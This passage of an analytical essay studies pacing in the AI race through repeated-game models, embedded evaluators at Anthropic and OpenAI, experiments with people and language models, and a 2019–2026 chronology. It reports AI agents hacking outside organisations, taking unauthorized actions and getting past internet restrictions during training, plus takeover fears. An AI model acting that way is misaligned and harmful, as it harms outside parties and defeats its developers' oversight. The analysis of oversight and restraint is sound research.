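Joint pacing is worth 0.4, so cheating does not pay as long as B(L) is no more than 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives L = 0.61. If the hazard is 0.6, the rates 2.4 and 2.9 become 2.1 and 2.6, and

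B(L) = 0.4762 − 0.0916e^(−2.1L).

This reaches 0.4 when e^(−2.1L) = 0.832, or L = 0.09. If a unit of time is ten years, as before, these are the longest lags that pacing can survive:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when firms think the danger is only just great enough to justify pacing. The limits of 5% and 10% are the model's two earlier cutoffs, and at 10% or above a firm paces even if it learns nothing about its rival. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

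Real lags probably do more harm than these figures suggest. A company can use an internal model to speed up its own research, so its secret lead may grow faster than 0.5L. Internal models can also cause damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

### What a rival can see from outside

A release is the easiest thing to observe. Competitors can test a new model within days and compare it with their own, but they cannot tell what the developer has built since.

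Computing power is partly visible to rivals, because large data centres are hard to hide and companies often announce them to investors years ahead. But nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model, serving customers or running safety tests. If a developer stopped training but kept its data centres running for other work, rivals could not see the change.

Rivals can learn something about a developer's priorities from its job advertisements and from researchers who move between companies, but this information is patchy and may be months old. A company hiring many safety researchers may also be training its next model at full speed. Rivals learn about internal models mostly from what the developer chooses to publish, from leaks and from accidents.

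A new data centre or a surprisingly strong model makes it more likely that a rival has sped up, but does not prove it. Green and Porter described noisy signals of this kind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise to pace verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He immediately committed Anthropic to the proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

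Fudenberg and Koh point out that an evaluator who tracks internal progress would shorten the lag or remove it. If developers put the hazard at 6% a year, pacing can last only if the lag is no more than 11 months, so it fails when internal models are a year ahead of releases. It could last if evaluators reported the internal models' capabilities every three months. Evaluators could also reduce false alarms by checking rumours. In the earlier example, cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% of years would shorten the necessary retaliation from three years to two and raise the value of the truce from 26.1 to 29.3.

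According to *Racing to Ruin*, a moderate improvement in speed can make things worse when trust is middling. But evaluators might increase trust as well as speed. In the example with a two-year delay, raising trust from 75% to 80% would make it possible again for developers to stop together.

Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to carry out the promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

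OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors, and their tasks are narrower:

- METR is carrying out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, which focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
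- Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, is spending six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is analysing them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares the two arrangements that involve six people each. The Anthropic column is based on Reuters, and the OpenAI column is based mostly on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

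| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like that of the internal risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI holds back for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto over findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes in support |

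Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

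Even with METR's wider access at Anthropic, a rival may not learn what it most needs to know. The evaluators mainly judge whether models are safe and whether the company keeps its commitments, rather than report how fast it is advancing. An evaluator without access to a model's architecture could also miss the new design that explains a sudden jump. And an evaluator who confirms that a company is going slowly today cannot know whether it will still be going slowly next year.

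Access does not guarantee a clear answer either. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report had said about AI systems automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the sample and wording were too weak to show much about the risk. If a company cannot measure how much AI is speeding up its research, an evaluator inside the company will struggle to tell a rival how large the speedup is. The review also came out about three months after the report, so such reviews would shorten a one-year lag but still leave a substantial one.

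The companies have reasons to keep some of this secret. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The facts needed to judge risk are often the ones a competitor would like to copy. Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so a suspicious rival might discount a favourable report.

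A developer can instead publish a measure of its own progress. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later released data on the perplexity of its models over time, and calls this an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a more capable model. Regular figures that covered unreleased models would be more direct evidence of a company's pace than a review of safeguards is, and they would not reveal how the company built the models. Rivals would still need someone inside the company to confirm that it had left no model out.

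## What people and language models do in experimental races

Under the folk theorem, patient rivals can hold back for ever, race for ever or do almost anything in between. To find out what people actually do, economists pay volunteers to play repeated games against each other. Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, but two 2026 studies use a simplified AI race, one with people and the other with language models.

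### Patience and the fear of cooperating alone

In a typical experiment, a computer decides at random after each round whether the game continues. The players know the chance of another round, which serves as the discount factor δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016; journal version 2018) is a survey that pools 15 papers in which 2,415 people made about 157,000 choices. Most of these people played many complete games in a row, so the survey can compare beginners with experienced players.

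The table gives the survey's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game. The payoffs are equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least one third.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

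Experienced players respond strongly to the prospect of meeting again, which is good evidence that restraint lasts because rivals can retaliate. But in players' first game, a much higher chance of another round raises cooperation by only about 13 percentage points. AI developers have competed over several generations of models, but they are like first-time players in that they have never finished one AI race and started another.

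The survey also shows that people cooperate more when δ is high enough for a grim trigger to sustain cooperation, but that they still often defect. In the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when δ satisfied the inequality, compared with 14% when it did not.

Much of the remaining variation comes from the risk of cooperating alone. Two of the experiments had the same chance of another round, 87.5%. With R = 3 and P = 1, the other payoffs were equivalent to the following:

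- In one experiment, T was about 3.7 and S about 0.3. A player should cooperate if the chance that the partner uses a grim trigger is at least 5%. By the seventh game, 86% of players cooperated in the first round.
- In the other, T was 4 and S was −6. The necessary chance was 35%, and only about a third of players cooperated.

A grim trigger could easily sustain cooperation in both. They differed most in how much a player lost by misjudging the partner, which does not appear in the inequality for δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people cooperate only when cooperation is the better choice even under serious doubt about the other player. If cooperation is an equilibrium but is not the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to use a grim trigger or always defect, people cooperate about as rarely as in a game played once.

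In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a truce is possible when δ is at least 0.5, but a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or race does better by holding back only when δ is above 0.6. The laboratory evidence suggests that a truce would seldom form between those values. It also supports the view that restraint can work as a signal, because a developer should be more willing to hold back if it is more confident that its rival will do the same, or if it would lose less should the rival race.

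### When everyone knows which round is the last

Backward induction implies that nobody will ever cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tested this on data from five earlier experiments with 340 people, then ran a new experiment.

In two-round games, hardly anyone cooperated, even in the first round. As people played more games, first-round cooperation fell from an already low level in four-round games but rose in games of eight or ten rounds. In most of the experiments, last-round cooperation was close to zero from the start or soon fell to that level.

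People learned to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until a certain round, as long as the partner does too, and then defects whatever the partner does. Once most players had learned to do this, the first defection came a little earlier in each successive game. Backward induction predicts change in this direction, but the unravelling was very slow. In simulations based on how individual players had learned, some cooperation survived even after long experience if the payoffs favoured it.

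A longer game normally encourages cooperation because there is more to gain from it, while the loss from trusting the wrong partner in the first round stays the same. In a new experiment, Embrey and colleagues changed the length of the game but kept the value of cooperating constant, and people cooperated in the first round at similar rates. The result suggests that people cooperate in longer games because cooperating is worth more, and not because they cannot reason backwards through many rounds, which is a common explanation.

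These results are evidence against the strongest version of the view that a known end prevents restraint. Ten rounds were long enough for many people to start by cooperating, even though they all knew when the game would end. Inexperience may even help AI developers show restraint, since people learned to defect earlier by playing the whole game repeatedly. However, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games of the same expected length and found less cooperation when players knew the end in advance than when it was random.

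The weaker version of the finish-line view is consistent with these results, because cooperation collapsed at the end of the game, and the end could matter most in a race to superintelligence. None of these prisoner's dilemmas offered a large prize to whoever was ahead at the end, so they cannot show how early people would defect to win one.

### An AI race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added such a prize. They recruited 471 people through an online platform, of whom 340 finished. Each person took the part of a company developing a technology and played one race against one other person, under these rules:

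- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
- Two safe players earn 1 each in that round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with a probability of 20%, so the average is nine rounds.
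- Whoever has taken more steps at the end wins a prize of 100. If they are level, each gets 50.
- The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The loser faces no such risk.

The players knew the rules and the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After each round they saw both companies' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

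Playing unsafe earns more in every round, whether the other player is safe (2.4 instead of 1) or unsafe (2 instead of 0.6), but the risk of a setback can make it worse overall. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe each get 9 × 1 from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. Two who are always unsafe each get 9 × 2 and half the prize, for a total of 68, but keep it only if they avoid a setback. If p is the maximum risk, each can expect 68 × (1 − p), which is less than 59 when p is above about 13% (1 − 59/68).

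A player who is always unsafe against one who is always safe expects 121.6 × (1 − p), and the safe player gets 5.4. Treating "always safe" and "always unsafe" as the only choices gives a single-period game for each group:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | stag hunt |

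The race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, and no group faced a maximum risk in that range. In the 60% and 90% groups, two players could do much better by both staying safe than by both racing, and neither could gain by switching from staying safe to always racing.

Against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe in just one round of a nine-round race gains a half-step lead, which is enough to win the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60%, this raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 103. Even at 90%, the expected payoff is about 99, because one unsafe round out of nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the groups. Fernández Domingos and Han find that the equilibrium strategies at 10% and 60% all lead to racing, and that starting safely and then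 copying the rival is an equilibrium only at 90%.

### What the players did

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%. People's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe choices either, though the researchers had expected it to. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.

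The 60% and 90% groups did not differ, and people in the 90% group chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they had the strongest reason to stay safe. This gives some reason to doubt that shared danger makes restraint in a competitor's own interest. The experiment does not test that view directly, though, because the danger was not shared.

With neither prediction confirmed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For a player who chose Safe in that round and is level with the rival, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would become an estimated chance of about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. In a separate analysis that allows for some pairs being more inclined to race than others throughout, the estimate is only 57%,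 and the difference from 50% could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

If the effect is real, it weakens the view that one developer's restraint only changes who leads, since that view assumes that rivals carry on as before. It would support views that depend on reciprocity, but reciprocity can reinforce unsafe choices as well as restraint. One unsafe choice made the next more likely, and people who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it more often later.

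The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind was associated with a higher chance of choosing Unsafe, for example 57% instead of 50%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that ignores how the effect of position depends on recent choices, players who are ahead appear slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. One reason is that unsafe choices put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to race from the start. To separate the effect of position from that of inclination, an experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random.

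This experiment offers only a hint that falling behind makes developers take more risks, though it may well do so. In Stafford and Trager's model, for example, a follower races while it is close enough to overtake. If falling behind does increase risk-taking, a developer that holds back alone will find it harder to continue as its rival pulls away, which would support the view that unilateral restraint achieves little.

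Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. This is reasonable, but we cannot tell from their results how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition, because every player had a rival and could win the same prize. The experiment had no comparison group that developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize.

### The same race between language models

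*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares the people in that experiment with language models playing the same race. The seven models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The OpenAI and Google models are smaller, cheaper versions, although the paper's subtitle refers to frontier models. Each model played against copies of itself.

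Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. The language models' average rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. The models also differed widely in how they responded to the maximum risk. The last row of the table shows the result of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in the version where players reliably copy whatever earns more.

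| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, choosing Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. A player would behave this way if it compared 59 with 68 × (1 − p) and assumed that the other player would do the same, although the results are not enough to establish that Claude Opus 5 made this calculation. The assumption was safe in this experiment because the other player was a copy. It remains unknown how the model would treat a rival that behaves differently.

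The paper's title refers to the variety of behaviour within each group. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play into 11 common patterns, though about 13% fitted none of them. All 11 patterns occurred among people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but over half of its records fitted none of the patterns. A researcher who used it in place of people because the averages matched would be misled about how people behave.

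Some of the models also differed from people in what their choices depended on. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, and of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was, and those of two Gemini models depended most on the maximum risk. So the results don't show whether language models in general reciprocate restraint.

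Pham and colleagues tested only the two OpenAI models in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, although Han and colleagues' theory suggests they would. This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

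GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind in these larger races. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When its instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem that affects the human data, which is that choosing Unsafe often makes a player more likely to be in the lead.

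Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious of six types to the most risk-loving raised the models' rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. If a company used a language model to advise it on competition with rivals, the advice might depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

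It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the same game was presented with a different story. The seven models may be much better at this, but their results don't include an equivalent test. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and conclude that a model's safety behaviour in such races is not a fixed property. They also warn against treating the Safe and Unsafe labels as measures of how safe a model is in general.

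### From players to companies

The stakes were tiny, since the prize of 100 was worth £2 and no player could earn more than £5 on top of a fixed £2. Someone with little to lose may choose Unsafe out of curiosity or boredom, even at a 90% risk. A company that could lose everything has more reason to be careful, but it may also be competing for a far larger prize, so higher stakes do not necessarily lead to more restraint.

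Companies should also make fewer careless choices than individuals do, because staff and boards can check a decision before it takes effect. In this race, that might make things worse, and it would help only if companies also had a way to get their rivals to play safe. To fit what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players barely respond to payoffs, so that a player comparing two strategies picks the one that earns 10 more only about 52% of the time. When the model's players respond strongly to payoffs, they race 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60%, although they would earn more than twice as much if they all played safe. People facing that risk played safe 44% of the time.

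The largest difference from a real AI race is that each player's risk affected only that player. The loser was completely protected from it, so when the maximum risk was 90%, losing could be better than winning. Suppose one player is always unsafe, while the other is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards. Over nine rounds, the loser finishes half a step behind and receives a payoff of 16.6, while the winner's expected payoff is only 11.8.

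With the same payoffs, if either company's setback ruined both, two companies that were always unsafe would both have to avoid a setback, so each could expect 68 × (1 − p)². Mutual safety would then be better once the maximum risk exceeded about 7%, instead of 13%, and the 10% group would be in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a deadlock. However, constant racing would still beat constant safety until the risk reached 51% against a safe rival and 92% against an unsafe one, as before. The companies would have more to gain from an agreement, but neither would have more reason to hold back alone. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that shared danger can make mutual restraint worthwhile long before it makes racing unattractive.

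The players also could not talk to each other. In a stag hunt, where both want to do whatever the other does, exchanging promises might have been enough to prevent constant racing at 60% and 90%. Promises would have helped less against a player who planned a single unsafe round at the end. Chief executives of AI companies can make such promises in public, so these experiments may understate how often companies could agree to hold back, but they don't show how often companies would keep their word.

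In other ways the players had an easier task than companies do. They knew the payoffs and the maximum risk exactly, and they saw their rival's choice as soon as each round ended. AI companies disagree about the danger and learn late, if at all, what their rivals are doing. Reciprocity is therefore probably stronger in these experiments than it would be between companies that keep their training runs secret.

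## How rivals answered each other's restraint, 2019 to 2026

AI companies have held back only a handful of times, and they have usually announced it afterwards. A rival can match such a move in three ways:

- Words: it says that it wants to slow down too.
- Transparency: it lets outsiders see as much as the first company did.
- Speed: it develops or releases models more slowly than it otherwise would have.

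Only matching speed is reciprocity in the sense of the repeated games, because words and transparency leave the race as fast as before.

### Before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake text. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. This restraint was public, and OpenAI gave up little by it, since it had no product to sell. It also did little to keep the model out of circulation, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model.

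Rivals could not respond to Anthropic's first act of restraint because they did not know about it. Anthropic later said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, other companies hurried to release their own chatbots, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic may have lost a great deal by waiting, because ChatGPT won a market that Claude might have entered first.

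In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that this was the second postponement and that Altman wanted time for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model in August. Neither this delay nor Anthropic's in 2022 seems to have slowed any competitor.

### The employees' letter and the summer pauses

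Anthropic made the first sacrifice of 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals knew about the model from April.

In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed publicly about who should control the pace of AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued on 3 June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. A day later, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause development, and promised to help build the systems for doing so.

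In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies (the number later grew) signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They did not ask any company to slow down, explaining that each was under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone.

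These executives risked little by signing, so their signatures were weak evidence of what their companies would do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which is a better reason for signing. Developers in a stag hunt need something like this, since each will hold back only if it expects the others to. But a developer can know that a rival's chief scientist worries about the pace without knowing whether the rival will slow down. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

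The first pauses came after accidents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

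Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it too had paused some training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes it as the second leading AI company to reveal such a step. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back. According to Axios, neither company was stopping altogether.

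Anthropic's pause may not have been a reply to OpenAI, even though Anthropic announced it 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. If the pause had lasted several weeks by 31 August, it probably began before OpenAI's announcement or at about the same time. Anthropic also had a separate reason to pause, because it had just discovered that its own models had attacked outsiders.

### The pledges of September

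On 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

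Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators, however, and did not promise that it would slow down on its own. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination between companies, and thought some kinds would be legally difficult without government support. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Altman replied within hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes him as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". The news agency ANI reported that Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support.

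Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, implying on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A rival that judged Musk and Zuckerberg only by their statements could easily have misread both, because Musk had matched Amodei's words without committing his company to anything, while Zuckerberg had rejected them even though Meta had recently held a model back.

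The pledges did have some downside for the two companies. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* on 16 September that they had unsettled some of the companies' customers. It was unclear how the pledges would affect the companies' planned share offerings.

### The models that followed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and two more advanced models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

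Some companies may have slowed down despite these releases. Large models take months to build, so the companies had probably done most of the work on the autumn's models before Amodei wrote. But rivals could not see any restraint in the releases.

More worryingly, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic might still have been holding back. If it could have tripled its speed, then doubling it showed restraint, but its rivals would see only that it had sped up.

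OpenAI made the largest visible sacrifice of the autumn. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during a training run on 20 September. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Three days later, news emerged that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU, OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns about the model.

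Rivals learned of both decisions within days, and Google launched the first of its Gemini 4 models within weeks. Google had probably planned the launch long before, so it was not necessarily trying to exploit OpenAI's pause. But OpenAI still lost time and a release while Google brought out new models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions) for the next generation than it had at the time. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident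 had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a leader is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. But the delay applies only to pretraining. Amodei says in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Existing models also stay on sale. The delay could therefore greatly affect Anthropic's competitive position and still postpone dangerous capabilities by only the two or three days that Lifland's group estimated.

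Amodei announced two further measures:

- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on the "costly delays" that resulted from setbacks in launching models inside and outside the company.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this rule experimental. It exempts safety work, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

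UA.News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to security, monitoring and safeguards teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic was unilaterally slowing one stage of its work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. METR's staff inside Anthropic could in principle check both dates, but a rival would have to trust what they reported.

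The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. Rivals who read the filing could have known about the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay.

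### OpenAI's statement the same day

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei published his own piece. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could change as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

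Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They called for shared standards so that caution would not put a developer at a disadvantage. They promised to publish OpenAI's perplexity figures over time, although these are commercially sensitive, and asked other frontier companies to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. They did not announce a new pause to match Anthropic's delay.

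OpenAI may have timed this statement with Amodei's essay in mind, but it had probably settled most of the content beforehand. The Tribune reported at the beginning of November that Altman wanted the requirement of human control to "ultimately constrain AI progress". The statement also built on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published on 22 November. Its release date, 30 November, was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, which Altman marked in a post that day, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

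Early reactions to Amodei's essay were mixed. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei had discussed aligning AI at length without mentioning how to align the officials who would regulate it. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi on 3 December, wanted Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everybody, and presumed the answer was no. The answer matters to rivals because they would learn from it how much restraint Anthropic would show in return if they offered to hold back for more than a few weeks.

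### Did one company's pause cause another's?

Two companies that pause in the same season may be responding to each other or to the same events, and the timing alone is weak evidence for either explanation. Suppose a company that reciprocates has an 80% chance of pausing after its rival does, and a company that reacts only to accidents has a 70% chance, because both companies have had accidents. An observer who initially considers the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of reciprocity only from 50% to 53% after seeing both companies pause.

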